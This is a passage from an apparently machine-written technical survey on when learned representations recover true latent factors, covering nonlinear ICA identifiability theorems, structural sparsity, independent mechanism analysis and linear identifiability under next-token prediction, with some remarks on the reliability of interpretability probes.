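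This requirement is somewhat circular. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) acknowledges that having an intervention for every factor already implies partial knowledge of all of them. For example, an editor who can change a paragraph's truthfulness and nothing else already has a working notion of truthfulness. This matters less in biology, where an experimenter can switch off a gene without knowing what it does.

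### Recovering only the chosen concepts

Someone monitoring a model may need only five of the 1,000 factors. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, show that recovering only the concepts of interest requires fewer conditions than recovering every factor. They define a concept as a direction a in the latent space, and its value for a text as the weighted sum a · z. The data consist of an unfiltered base set and several filtered sets. Each filtered set keeps mainly the examples whose values on one or more concepts, measured with Gaussian noise, are close to chosen targets.

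When we compare the log densities of a filtered set and the base set, the unknown mixing function and the unknown base distribution cancel, leaving a quadratic function of only the concepts used in that filter. So the number of datasets needed depends on the number of chosen concepts, not on the size of the latent space. For n concepts, n + 2 datasets are typically enough, and the theorem recovers each concept separately, up to the concepts' order, scale and zero point. Five concepts in a space of 1,000 dimensions need seven datasets, whereas an iVAE-style proof would need 11.

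The filters must be diverse. For every two concepts, some dataset must filter on the first but not the second, and the target values must vary enough. The analyst doesn't have to know which concepts each filter used. But whoever made the datasets needed some way to measure the concepts, even if noisily, such as a judge of truthfulness to filter for truthful text.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with two to four concepts in three to eight dimensions, and got MCC scores between 0.86 and 0.98. They also used their framework to make LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more truthful by adding a vector to its internal states. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best earlier method they tried. They assumed that the model represents truth as a direction, so this experiment doesn't test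 whether training would recover the concept of truth.

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, avoid the iVAE's requirement on the number of classes by using which classes affect which concepts. Suppose that being a review affects a text's tone and truthfulness, being a textbook affects its truthfulness and difficulty, and being a children's story affects its tone and difficulty. Each concept is then affected by its own set of classes, and no set contains another. Their main condition, structural diversity, amounts to requiring this. Thirteen classes have 1,716 different subsets of six, none of which contains another, so they could in principle satisfy the condition for 1,000 concepts.

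The theorem also assumes that the concepts are independent given the classes, and that the learned model uses no more links between classes and concepts than actually exist. Its proof takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, which is awkward when a class is binary, such as whether a text is a review. If the diversity condition fails for some concepts, others may still be recoverable. Comparing two classes can separate the concepts that only one of them affects from those the other affects. But dog breeds that all share "barks" and "furry" would remain indistinguishable.

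Tests on artificial data supported the theorem. On five sets of images, Zheng and colleagues varied one recovered concept at a time and found changes they could name, such as the sleeve length of a pullover or the heel height of a boot. Judging these images by eye gives weaker evidence than comparing the recovered concepts with known factors, and none of the tests used text.

### How much data would it take?

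All these theorems assume unlimited data. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) gave the first guarantees for finite samples. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a sharper bound for generalized contrastive learning. To reach an error ε = 1 − MCC with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples must be proportional to

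(d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where d is the number of factors and Δ measures how much the factors' distribution differs between the two most similar conditions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many examples. The proof assumes a smooth mixing function, a network of limited complexity and a well-behaved training loss. It also assumes that training finds the best solution, or that the loss has a shape that leads gradient descent there.

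A positive Δ is a much weaker condition than the iVAE's. Websites that differ only in tone have a positive Δ, but their data can't identify truthfulness. The bound is therefore useful only if identifiability has been established separately.

Jiang's simulations give conflicting results on how much data is needed. One experiment gives a rule of 500 examples per factor for an error of 0.10 when Δ = 1, which would mean 5,000 examples for ten factors and 500,000 for 1,000. But another experiment with ten factors, 5,000 examples and the same Δ had errors between 0.53 and 0.65. More data barely changed the error in the best training setup, and the error rose in others. Even when training started near the true solution, going from 500 to 10,000 examples only reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.51, whereas the theory predicts a fall by a factor of about 4.5. Jiang blames imperfect optimisation, which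 is plausible, but a developer still can't use the rule to plan a training run.

### What could serve as u for text?

Text often comes with a record of its source, date, language or author, which can serve as the side variable u. If u has V values, the iVAE's condition allows at most (V − 1)/k factors. The table shows this limit for k = 2 and several example values of V.

| Side variable | Values | Most factors |
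|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 | 49 |
| Month, over 20 years | 240 | 119 |
| Day, over 20 years | 7,305 | 3,652 |
| Source website | 10,000 | 4,999 |
| Author | 100,000 | 49,999 |

These are upper limits. Splitting months into days adds values of u, but consecutive days may have almost the same distribution of factors. Their difference vectors are then nearly dependent, and small errors in estimating the distributions become large errors in the recovered factors. Authors offer the most values but may have written only a few texts each. (The next token can also play a role like that of u, with one value for each entry in the vocabulary.)

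Combining side variables can produce many combinations but support few additional factors. A hundred languages and 240 months make 24,000 combinations, but if language and month contribute additively to the weights λ, the difference vectors span at most 99 + 239 = 338 dimensions, which is enough for 169 factors. More factors would be possible only if the effect of the month differed between languages.

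If training used edited pairs of sentences, and each kind of edit worked as a perfect intervention on one factor, 1,000 factors would need 1,000 kinds of edit, plus the unedited text. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) applies a version of this idea to models that are already trained. It uses pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts, such as an English word and its French translation, to find directions in a model's internal states. In one test, the researchers learned an English-to-French direction from words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects. Methods that had separated the concepts more cleanly produced shifted states closer to those of the real French words. The method's guarantee assumes that the model already represents concepts as directions, and the researchers call their evidence preliminary.

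## What can be gained by restricting how factors produce data?

Methods that use side variables place almost no restrictions on the mixing function f, but they need data from many different conditions. Another approach is to restrict f, so that fewer alternative models can explain the data. Most such restrictions concern the Jacobian J, whose entry in row i and column k, ∂xᵢ/∂zₖ, measures how a small change in factor k affects observed variable i.

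### Factors that share some words but not others

Suppose a corpus of long texts has three independent factors, and we observe how often three words occur in each text. The table shows which factors affect each word.

| Word | Tone | Truthfulness | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lovely" | ✓ | | ✓ |
| "roughly" | | ✓ | ✓ |
| "honestly" | ✓ | ✓ | |

No single word isolates a factor, but pairs of words do. Tone is the only factor that affects both "lovely" and "honestly", and the other two pairs isolate truthfulness and formality. Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, call this property structural sparsity. If Fᵢ is the set of factors that affect observed variable i, then for every factor k there must be a set Cₖ of observed variables with

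⋂ Fᵢ = {k}, taking the intersection over all i in Cₖ.

Equivalently, no factor's list of affected words may lie entirely inside another's.

Their theorem needs no side variable, and its only assumption about the factors' distributions is that the factors are independent. If f is smooth and invertible, and the learned model's table has no more marks than the true one, training recovers the factors, though possibly in a different order and with each factor's scale stretched. To see why, suppose a rival model rotates tone and truthfulness into two blends. Both blends affect "lovely" and "roughly", and at least one affects "honestly". With formality's two marks, the rival's table has at least seven marks, which is more than the true table's six. Under similar conditions, counting marks even identifies Gaussian factors in a linear mixture, where independence alone fails.

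Counting marks doesn't exclude every rival, however. Darmois's construction turns the three word rates into three independent components. The first affects all three words, the second affects "roughly" and "honestly", and the third affects only "honestly", again making six marks. The third component must change tone, truthfulness and formality together so that their effects on the other two words cancel exactly. The theorem also assumes that such cancellation does not occur throughout the corpus. Zheng, Ng and Zhang present this assumption as a way to avoid ill-posed cases, but in this example it is the only part of the theorem that excludes Darmois's solution. Nobody can check it directly without knowing the true factors.

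In simulations, a model trained with a sparsity penalty on data that met the assumptions recovered the factors better than a baseline whose data did not. Its scores also stayed stable as the number of factors grew, while the baseline's fell. However, the penalty as the researchers write it applies to the Jacobian of the learned unmixing function, and the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually not sparse. For example, if every marked effect in the table above had strength 1, the inverse matrix would contain no zeros. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the training method than for the theorem. In a test on drawings of triangles, the recovered variables appeared to control rotation, width, height and grey level, but the researchers judged this by eye.

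Zheng, Ng and Zhang also describe cases where the condition fails. If the microphones recording animals in a safari park are all close together, every microphone picks up nearly every animal. A process can also be simple without being sparse. For example, the sun's rays affect all shadows in almost the same way, but each shadow depends on a huge number of rays.

A single factor that affects everything breaks the condition for all the others, because it belongs to every intersection. If tone also affected "roughly", no set of words would isolate truthfulness or formality, and the 2022 theorem would guarantee nothing about any factor, including tone.

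*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) relaxes the theorem in two ways. The first reintroduces a side variable u, but only for the factors that violate structural sparsity. Suppose the distributions of n_D factors change with u, and these factors may depend on one another, while the rest are independent of them and keep the same distribution. Then n_D + 1 sufficiently different values of u separate the changing group from the rest, and structural sparsity only has to hold among the rest. In the example above, two websites that differed only in tone would be enough. Once tone is separated out, "lovely" isolates formality and "honestly" isolates truthfulness.

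The second relaxation allows more observed variables than factors, as when an image has thousands of pixels and a dozen factors, whereas the original theorem required equal numbers. It needs no side variable. Zheng and Zhang generated random tables in which each cell had a 50% chance of being marked. The condition rarely held when the numbers were equal, but almost always held when there were enough extra observed variables. This is because the chance that one factor's marks all lie inside another's is (3/4)ᵐ with m observed variables. Ten factors form 90 ordered pairs, so we should expect about five violations with ten observed variables, but only about 0.001 with forty. Real effects are not random in this way, however, and adding more words does not help if tone affects all of them.

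### Factors with perpendicular effects

A table of marks records only whether a factor has an effect. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA), the proposal of Gresele and colleagues, restricts the directions of the effects instead. It assumes that the columns of J are perpendicular at every point, or

log |det J| = Σₖ log ‖∂f/∂zₖ‖.

VAEs happen to favour this arrangement, as explained earlier. Gresele and colleagues propose it as an assumption about how the data arose. At a party, each person's position affects how the microphones record their voice, and people don't normally choose their positions to suit one another or the microphones. If the directions of the factors' effects are random and independent, and there are many dimensions, the directions will be nearly perpendicular. Deliberate tuning can violate the assumption. Zheng, Ng and Zhang give the example of a cinema, where engineers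 adjust each loudspeaker to suit the others.

The right-hand side minus the left is zero only when the columns are perpendicular. This difference is the bracket in Reizinger and colleagues' formula for VAEs, and Gresele and colleagues call its average over the data the IMA contrast. Reordering the factors or stretching their scales doesn't change the contrast.

They prove that Darmois's solutions always have a positive contrast if at least two observed variables are dependent. In Darmois's construction, the first observed variable depends on one component, the second on two, and so on, so J is triangular. The last column's only nonzero entry is in the last row, so the other columns can be perpendicular to it only if their entries in that row are zero. Repeating the argument for each earlier column leaves a diagonal matrix. Each observed variable would then depend only on its own component,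 so the observed variables would be independent, contrary to the assumption.

Their result for the disguised rotation is narrower. It assumes that at least one factor is non-Gaussian and that f is conformal, meaning it preserves all angles, not just those between the columns of J. It does not cover rotations that only exchange the non-Gaussian factors with others. Gresele and colleagues therefore ruled out the first of the two best-known families of false solutions but only part of the second, and they say they do not have a full identifiability proof.

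Their experiments were encouraging. For 1,000 random mixtures of two factors, every Darmois solution they trained had a contrast clearly above zero. They also mixed five factors with random neural networks, which violate the assumption more as they gain layers. The true solution's contrast rose with the number of layers, but it usually stayed below that of the Darmois solutions. They then trained models to recover five or seven factors, with and without a penalty on the contrast. Most models fitted the data well either way, but those trained with the penalty recovered the factors better.

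### How rigid does the mixing have to be?

*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) compares several classes of mixing function. The third column of the table gives the number of equations J must satisfy at each point with ten factors and ten observed variables.

| Mixing function | Condition on J | Equations | Identifiable? |
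|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | Perpendicular columns of equal length | 54 | Yes |
| Orthogonal (IMA) | Perpendicular columns | 45 | Locally, with no global proof |
| Volume-preserving | Determinant of 1 | 1 | No, not even locally |

Buchholz and colleagues prove that three or more conformally mixed factors, at most one of them Gaussian, can be recovered up to order, sign, a shift and a common scale. A similar theorem covers two factors with bounded ranges. But a conformal map between spaces of the same dimension, if that dimension is at least three, has little more freedom than a linear map. By a theorem of Liouville's, it can only shift, rotate, reflect and rescale, with or without an inversion that exchanges points near some centre with points far from it. The class of conformal maps is larger when there are more observed variables than factors.

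Orthogonal maps are much more flexible, and some data can be explained by more than one set of factors. If the data form a round Gaussian cloud, for example, the two independent factors could be horizontal and vertical position, or they could be distance from the centre and direction. Lines of equal distance and lines of equal direction cross at right angles, so both explanations satisfy IMA, and we couldn't tell which is correct even with unlimited data. Buchholz and colleagues find similar ambiguities for any smooth distribution that looks the same after every rotation. They regard these cases as exceptional and conjecture that orthogonal mixing is identifiable for typical data.

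They prove local identifiability. Suppose an analyst knows the initial mixing function, which then changes gradually, and also knows how it changes for factor values near the edges of their range. If the function stays orthogonal throughout and changes smoothly enough, the data determine the rest of the change. Without the restriction to orthogonal functions, the data don't determine it, because a gradual twist in the middle of the range can leave their distribution unchanged. Even among orthogonal functions, there might still be a completely different solution that no gradual change can reach.

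Volume-preserving functions can compress one direction if they stretch another to compensate. Buchholz and colleagues compare these functions to a fluid being stirred, and show how to build false solutions even when the analyst knows the distribution of the factors.

### Hidden clusters in place of observed conditions

A restriction on f can also work together with one on the factors. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, assume that the factors come from a mixture of J Gaussian clusters,

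p(z) = Σⱼ λⱼ N(z; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

where cluster j has weight λⱼ, mean μⱼ and covariance matrix Σⱼ. They also assume that f is piecewise affine, which means that within each region of the factor space it is a linear map plus a shift. Many ordinary neural networks compute functions of this kind. The cluster label plays the role of u, but nobody observes it, and the analyst doesn't need to know how many clusters there are.

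If f is also continuous and never sends two different points to the same place, both f and the distribution of the factors are identifiable up to a linear map and a shift. Within one region, the data are a linear image of part of the mixture, and a Gaussian mixture is so smooth that its exact density on a small patch determines it everywhere. If f folds the space, so that different points land in the same place, the data may not determine the mixture. Kivva and colleagues give the example of three equally weighted clusters of the same width, centred at −2, −1 and 3. If f takes absolute values, these clusters produce the same data distribution as clusters centred at −2, 1 and 3.

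To separate the factors, they need two more conditions. The factors must be independent within each cluster, and there must be two clusters between which every factor's variance changes by a different ratio. Let A be the remaining linear blend, and D₁ and D₂ the diagonal matrices of the factors' variances in those clusters. The blended covariances are M₁ = A D₁ Aᵀ and M₂ = A D₂ Aᵀ, so

M₁M₂⁻¹ = A (D₁D₂⁻¹) A⁻¹.

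The columns of A are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variance ratios. If the ratios all differ, the eigenvectors are unique up to order and scale. The two websites in the previous section would meet this condition even without their labels, because only the variance of truthfulness differs between them. Two clusters can be enough for any number of factors, whereas an iVAE with k = 2 needs 2n + 1 conditions for n factors. Fewer are needed here because the restriction on f leaves only a matrix to determine.

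Kivva and colleagues simulated 50 small models, and in each one the true parameters were the unique best fit. They also trained a related model ten times on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and compared the learned factors between runs. The average correlation was 0.91 on a lenient score and 0.70 on a stricter one. These scores measure only agreement between runs, because the true factors behind handwriting are unknown.

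### Concepts built from other concepts

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) applies a sparsity condition like that of Zheng, Ng and Zhang to a hierarchy of concepts. It starts from causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. In the hierarchy, a high-level concept such as "bicycle" depends on lower-level ones such as wheels and a frame, and it restricts how they can fit together. The minimality condition requires each lower-level concept to be the only part shared by some set of higher-level concepts. If the learned model also gives no concept more parts than it really has, the theorem guarantees that the model recovers every concept at every level, up to the order of the concepts and a stretching of each one's scale.

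However, the theorem does use side variables. Its proof treats the captions paired with the images as a side variable for the top level, then uses each recovered level to identify the one below. As in the previous section, the concepts must vary in enough different ways.

Kong and colleagues tested the approach on two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell, which turn noise into a picture step by step. They trained sparse autoencoders on the generators' internal states at three noise levels and used a causal discovery algorithm to link the resulting features into a graph. In a picture of a cat, a feature from the noisiest step covered the whole face, and features from the least noisy step covered the eyes or mouth. Switching off the strongest feature changed images much more at the noisiest step (0.220 on a scale of perceptual difference) than at the least noisy step (0.002).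 They also used the features to suppress nudity. On one benchmark, the rate of detected nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.25%, the lowest of the methods compared, but other methods did better on two of the four benchmarks.

These results show that the features are useful for editing images, but they don't test whether the method recovers the true concepts, because nobody knows what those concepts are for these generators. The theorem requires few links between concepts, but the autoencoders instead limit how many features are active at once. Both generators had already been trained, so this is post-hoc interpretability rather than training a model to have readable representations.

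### Which assumptions can be checked?

Data can sometimes show that a restriction on f is false, but not that it is true. If no conformal function can turn independent factors into the observed data, the mixing was not conformal. If training can reduce the IMA contrast only by fitting the data worse, that is evidence against perpendicular effects. But a good fit doesn't confirm the assumption, because a false solution may satisfy it when the true one does not. For example, if all three factors affected all three words in the first table, the true table would have nine marks, and Darmois's solution, which has six, would incur a smaller sparsity penalty. An inspector could catch this mistake because Darmois's table fails the intersection condition, but other false solutions might satisfy it.

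Kivva and colleagues' basic assumptions are even harder to refute. Gaussian mixtures and piecewise affine networks can each approximate any distribution, so some model that meets the assumptions will fit almost any data. The reasons for a restriction must therefore come largely from knowledge of how the data arose. For example, someone who places microphones in separate rooms has good reason to expect sparse effects. Zheng and Zhang suggest choosing the observed variables so that their condition holds.

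Even a well-supported assumption is rarely exactly true. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) argues that identifiability results matter in practice only if they still hold approximately when their assumptions are mildly violated. It proves such a result for mixing functions that almost preserve local distances, but doesn't cover slightly dependent factors or limited data. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) shows that groups of factors can remain exactly recoverable if the error in the assumed structure stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, recovery is approximate, with a bound on the error.

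The theorems in this section don't come with such bounds. Under structural sparsity, a tiny effect adds a mark to the table just as a large one does. The IMA contrast at least measures how far a solution is from the ideal, and the experiment with random networks suggests moderate violations are tolerable.

The flexibility of the model in Kivva and colleagues' theorem is a reason for concern. Any smooth mixing function and its disguised rotation produce identical data from different factors. Piecewise affine functions can approximate both as closely as we like, and a Gaussian mixture can approximate the distribution of the factors. The two resulting models satisfy the basic assumptions and produce almost identical data, but no linear map comes close to relating their factors. By the theorem, unlimited data would still distinguish them, but with a finite corpus, or an assumption that is only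 roughly true, it may be impossible to tell which is right. Kivva and colleagues leave robustness and the amount of data needed to future work.

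## What does next-token prediction already determine?

Language model developers rarely supply labelled conditions or restrict how hidden factors produce text. But each context in a corpus comes with an observed next token, and predicting this token perfectly largely determines a model's last hidden state.

### Two models with the same predictions

Roeder, Metz and Kingma prove this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Their argument takes only a few lines. For any two tokens a and b, the softmax denominators cancel in the ratio of their probabilities. Only the hidden state h(x) for the context x and the two token vectors remain:

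log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = h(x) · [w(a) − w(b)].

A second model with hidden states h′ and token vectors w′ makes the same predictions. Its log-ratios are therefore the same too:

h(x) · [w(a) − w(b)] = h′(x) · [w′(a) − w′(b)].

This is one equation, and a hidden state has d entries. We therefore choose d pairs of tokens and make the differences between their vectors the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second:

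Lᵀ h(x) = L′ᵀ h′(x).

If both matrices are invertible, then

h(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ h′(x) = A h′(x).

The matrix A contains only token vectors, so the same A works for every context. The diversity condition is the assumption that d suitable pairs exist. It requires at least d + 1 tokens, and a model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands and a few thousand dimensions easily has enough. Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights make an exact failure of the condition essentially impossible.

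The theorem establishes agreement between models (statistical identifiability) and does not involve the true factors z. For example, take the warm, mostly false paragraph from the toy corpus, with factors (0.6, −0.8). Suppose one model's hidden state is this pair, and two of its three token vectors differ from the third by (1, 1) and (1, −1). The two log-ratios are −0.2 and 1.4, so the tokens have probabilities of 14%, 69% and 17%. A second model's hidden state is the sum and difference of the factors, here (−0.2, 1.4), and its token differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). It makes the same predictions as the first model for this paragraph and every other one, so the two have the same training loss, even though only the first keeps tone and truthfulness separate.

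The first equation also limits what the last hidden state can contain. Since d log-ratios determine h(x), two contexts with the same next-token probabilities must have the same last hidden state. If a paragraph's truthfulness does not change the next-token probabilities, no probe can detect it in that state.

Roeder and colleagues tested how closely trained models approach this ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two representations correlate most strongly. On small photographs, pairs of networks became more linearly similar with more data and with wider layers. They also compared four published sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Hidden states correlated more strongly between models at the last layer than at three earlier layers.

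### Which linear properties do equally good models share?

The four GPT-2 models have hidden states of different sizes, which the theorem doesn't cover. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes both the requirement of equal sizes and the diversity condition. Without the diversity condition, every token vector could have a zero in its third place, for example. The third entry of the hidden state would then never affect a score, so two models could store completely different things there. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when the parts of their vectors that affect the scores have the same number of dimensions and match up to a linear map.

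They then ask which linear patterns such models have in common. Researchers have often found that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the directions that affect the scores, this is equivalent to a statement about predictions alone:

log [p(easy | x) / p(easiest | x)] = β log [p(lucky | x) / p(luckiest | x)] for every context x,

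with a fixed number β. Every model with the same predictions must therefore have the same pattern.

A second pattern concerns questions. Let s be a text and q a question added after it, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents q linearly if, in the directions relevant to the answer,

h(s followed by q) = A_q h(s) + a_q,

where the matrix A_q and the vector a_q are the same for every text. A linear probe on h(s) can then read off the answer before anyone asks the question. Marconato and colleagues prove that, if the directions involved affect the scores, either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do.

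| Property of one model | Shared by all models with the same predictions? |
|---|---|
| Two token differences are parallel | Yes, within the directions that affect the scores |
| A linear probe can read off the answer to a question | Yes, if the directions involved affect the scores |
| Two concepts have perpendicular directions | No |
| A concept has its own entry in the hidden state | No |

The last two rows follow from the freedom to choose any invertible A, which can tilt directions and blend entries.

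This result means that a successful probe isn't just an accident of one training run. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular question has the property. The probe also recovers the answer the model would predict, which may be false. If people usually reply "yes" when asked whether a popular myth is true, a model that predicts their replies perfectly will also predict "yes", and the probe will reproduce the error.

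### When classification recovers the true factors

To get from agreement to recovery, we need an assumption about how the data arose. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the factors of each example form a point z on a sphere. Each class c has a centre v_c, and its examples scatter symmetrically around it with density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z), so a larger κ means a tighter cluster. The paper also assumes that the mixing function is continuous and never sends two different points to the same observation.

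If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true log-ratio of two classes:

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = κ (v_a − v_b) · z.

This has the same form as the log-ratio in a softmax classifier, with z in place of the hidden state. The earlier derivation therefore applies with the true process as the second model, and it gives h(x) = Az. A perfectly trained classifier recovers the factors up to a linear map, provided that the class centres are numerous and spread out enough. The labels act as a side variable that shifts the factors' average position, so they don't have to name the factors. Because only the averages shift, the recovered factors remain linearly mixed, as with Gaussian factors whose means alone change.

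In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the hidden states explained 99.8% of the variation in the true factors. This fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors in much tighter clusters (κ = 50). When the scatter violated the method's assumptions, the map explained 99.6% of the variation if the scatter was Gaussian, but only 85.4% if it followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

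Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to predict an image's category, then looked for other factors in the networks' representations. On Shapes3D, linear predictions of an object's size had a correlation of 0.99 with its true size when made from the representation, but only 0.21 when made from the raw pixels. However, the representation had 512 entries, and the result shows only that size could be predicted linearly from them. This is weaker than the theorem's conclusion that the whole representation is a linear function of the factors.

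For a language model, the class would be the next token. All the contexts that precede "the" would have to form one round cluster, even though "the" can appear in a recipe, a threat or a proof. The theorem shows that training on prediction can recover factors without labels for them, but its assumptions describe text poorly.

### Hidden states as log-posteriors

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, use a model closer to language. Their latent factors are discrete concepts, such as whether a text is formal, and may depend on one another in any way. Let c be a complete combination of values for all the concepts. Given c, the context x and the next token y are independent. The posterior p(c | x) is the probability of that combination given the context, and for any next token y,

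log p(y | x) = Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x) + Σ p(c | y) log p(y | c) − Σ p(c | y) log p(c | x, y),

where each sum runs over all combinations c. Now subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀. The left side becomes h(x) · [w(y) − w(y₀)]. On the right, the first sum gives a weighted sum of log-posteriors, the second gives a constant, and the third is an error term. If the error is negligible, d such equations give

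h(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b.

The hidden state is then a linear function of how strongly the context supports each combination of concepts. Besides perfect prediction and diverse token vectors, the result needs three conditions:

1. The context and the next token together leave almost no doubt about the concepts. The most likely combination has probability 1 − ε, with ε close to 0.
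2. For the tokens used in the proof, replacing one with another hardly changes p(c | y). The total change must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|.
3. The same replacement changes log p(c | x, y) by at most a small δ for every combination.

Read literally, the third condition undermines the result. By Bayes' rule, it implies that the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities is nearly the same for every combination of concepts, and therefore in every context. But the last hidden state varies between contexts only through such ratios, so making δ smaller reduces both the error and the variation that the theorem is supposed to explain. The proof doesn't show that the error shrinks faster than the variation.

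Liu and colleagues concede that the second condition is hard to verify. Using the outputs of 27 linear probes as a rough proxy for the posterior, they found small changes between concepts. But the theorem requires ε to be near 0, and their proxy for ε was about 0.75 or higher in 95% of cases.

Even if the theorem holds, recovering the concepts is another matter. The matrix A acts on all combinations of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The hidden state of a Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 entries, so A cannot in general be inverted. The position would be much better if the concepts were independent given the context, because 20 log-odds would then determine all the combinations. But context often leaves concepts tied together. The author of an ambiguous review, for example, may be either sincere and pleased or sarcastic and annoyed. (Knowing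 that few concepts are active at once could also help, up to a limit on their number.)

In the simulations, Liu and colleagues generated binary concepts from random causal graphs and trained a network to predict a hidden part of each observation from the rest. Linear classifiers identified the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. This fits the theorem, since more observed variables leave less doubt about the concepts. The pattern held for different graphs with four to eight concepts.

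Real text isn't labeled with its latent concepts, so Liu and colleagues tested language models indirectly. They used word pairs that differ in one of 27 concepts, such as "actor" and "actress" or "Austria" and "Vienna". For each concept, they computed the difference between the hidden states of the paired words and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides of the pairs apart. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, each classifier aligned with its own concept's difference and much less with the others. For Pythia and Llama 2, this held when they used separate halves of the pairs for the two steps, and they used shuffled labels to rule out chance.

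These tests support the idea that such concepts have distinct directions in the last layer. They are weak evidence for the log-posterior formula, because any theory that gives each concept its own direction would predict similar results. Most of the pairs also concern grammar or translation. A later test on Pythia gave similar results for eight more contrasts, including "authentic" and "fake", but representing the meaning of the word "fake" is very different from detecting a false claim.

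Liu and colleagues also tried to separate the concepts with four types of SAE. For each concept, they compared the best-matching SAE feature with a supervised probe's estimate of the concept's probability. In the largest Pythia model they tried, the average correlation was between 0.70 and 0.77, depending on the SAE type, where perfect recovery would give 1.

### Do earlier layers agree as well?

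All the results so far concern the last hidden state, but researchers often find concepts most clearly in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues note that the linear patterns for these concepts sometimes fade or change before the output. The middle layers can also hold information needed to predict later tokens but not the next one.

Hyvärinen and colleagues asked in their 2023 review whether earlier layers could inherit a guarantee from the last one. Nelson and colleagues give a partial answer. Suppose two trained networks compute the same outputs, and that the layers after some intermediate point stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The two intermediate representations then match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

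ε = C √(2L + L²),

where C does not depend on the model. This would be a stronger kind of agreement than a linear map, because rotations preserve angles and distances. If the later layers distort distances by at most 1%, the bound is 0.14C. At 10% it is already 0.46C, and at 100% it is 1.73C.

Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks that compress and rebuild images of handwritten digits. They controlled the distortion in these networks through the activation function, and pairs of networks matched more closely when the distortion was lower. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in general, although many common training techniques push networks towards it.

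For monitoring, the lower limit on shrinking is the more worrying part of the condition. If moving along some direction in a middle layer leaves the output unchanged, no finite L satisfies the condition, and two models could store different information in that direction. The guarantee is therefore weakest for information that a model stores but does not express in its output.

### Nearly equal predictions

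These theorems assume perfect prediction, which no real model achieves. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons why more training may not fix this. A hidden state with a fixed number of entries may be too small to express the true probabilities, and softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, even when its true probability is zero. So we need to know whether models with almost the same predictions have almost the same hidden states.

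Nielsen and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that two models can make nearly the same predictions without having similar representations. The usual measure of the gap between two sets of predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which next-token training minimises between the data and the model. It averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under the first model, so even large disagreements about tokens that are very unlikely under the first model contribute almost nothing.

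Two models can make nearly the same predictions even when no linear map relates their representations. Suppose there are four tokens, whose vectors have length 10 and point east, north, west and south. A model represents context A by an arrow of length 1 pointing 20 degrees north of east, and context B by one pointing 20 degrees south of east. A second model is identical except that it swaps these two arrows. Both models give the east token a probability of 99.7% in both contexts. A linear map that swaps the arrows must also turn north into south, so it can't relate the two models if they both represent a third context by an arrow pointing north.

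Yet the KL divergence between the two models' predictions is only 0.017 in contexts A and B, and zero in the third. Doubling the length of the token vectors reduces it to about 0.00009, while the hidden states differ as much as before. If north meant "true" in the first model, an inspector who applied that label to the second would misread both A and B.

According to Nelson and colleagues, Nielsen and colleagues also construct a different distance between predictions, for which closeness does imply similar hidden states in the last layer. In the example, such a distance would have to be sensitive to the reversed ratio between the north and south tokens, which barely affects the ordinary training loss because both tokens are very unlikely.

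Nelson and colleagues compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the average mismatch between their representations as a fraction of the representation's diameter. Reordering the entries left an error of 0.219, the best rotation reduced it to 0.150, and the best linear map reduced it to 0.131. They call this excellent alignment, but for a pair of image models trained to fill in missing patches, the best linear map left an error of only 0.036. Applying linear ICA to each Pythia run separately, which needs no matching between the runs, gave an error of 0.202, about a quarter of the improvement from the best rotation. A label found in one run is therefore a reasonable first guess for the next, but someone relying on it would need to test it again, even if the two runs had almost the same loss.

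## Can sparsity separate the factors that remain blended?

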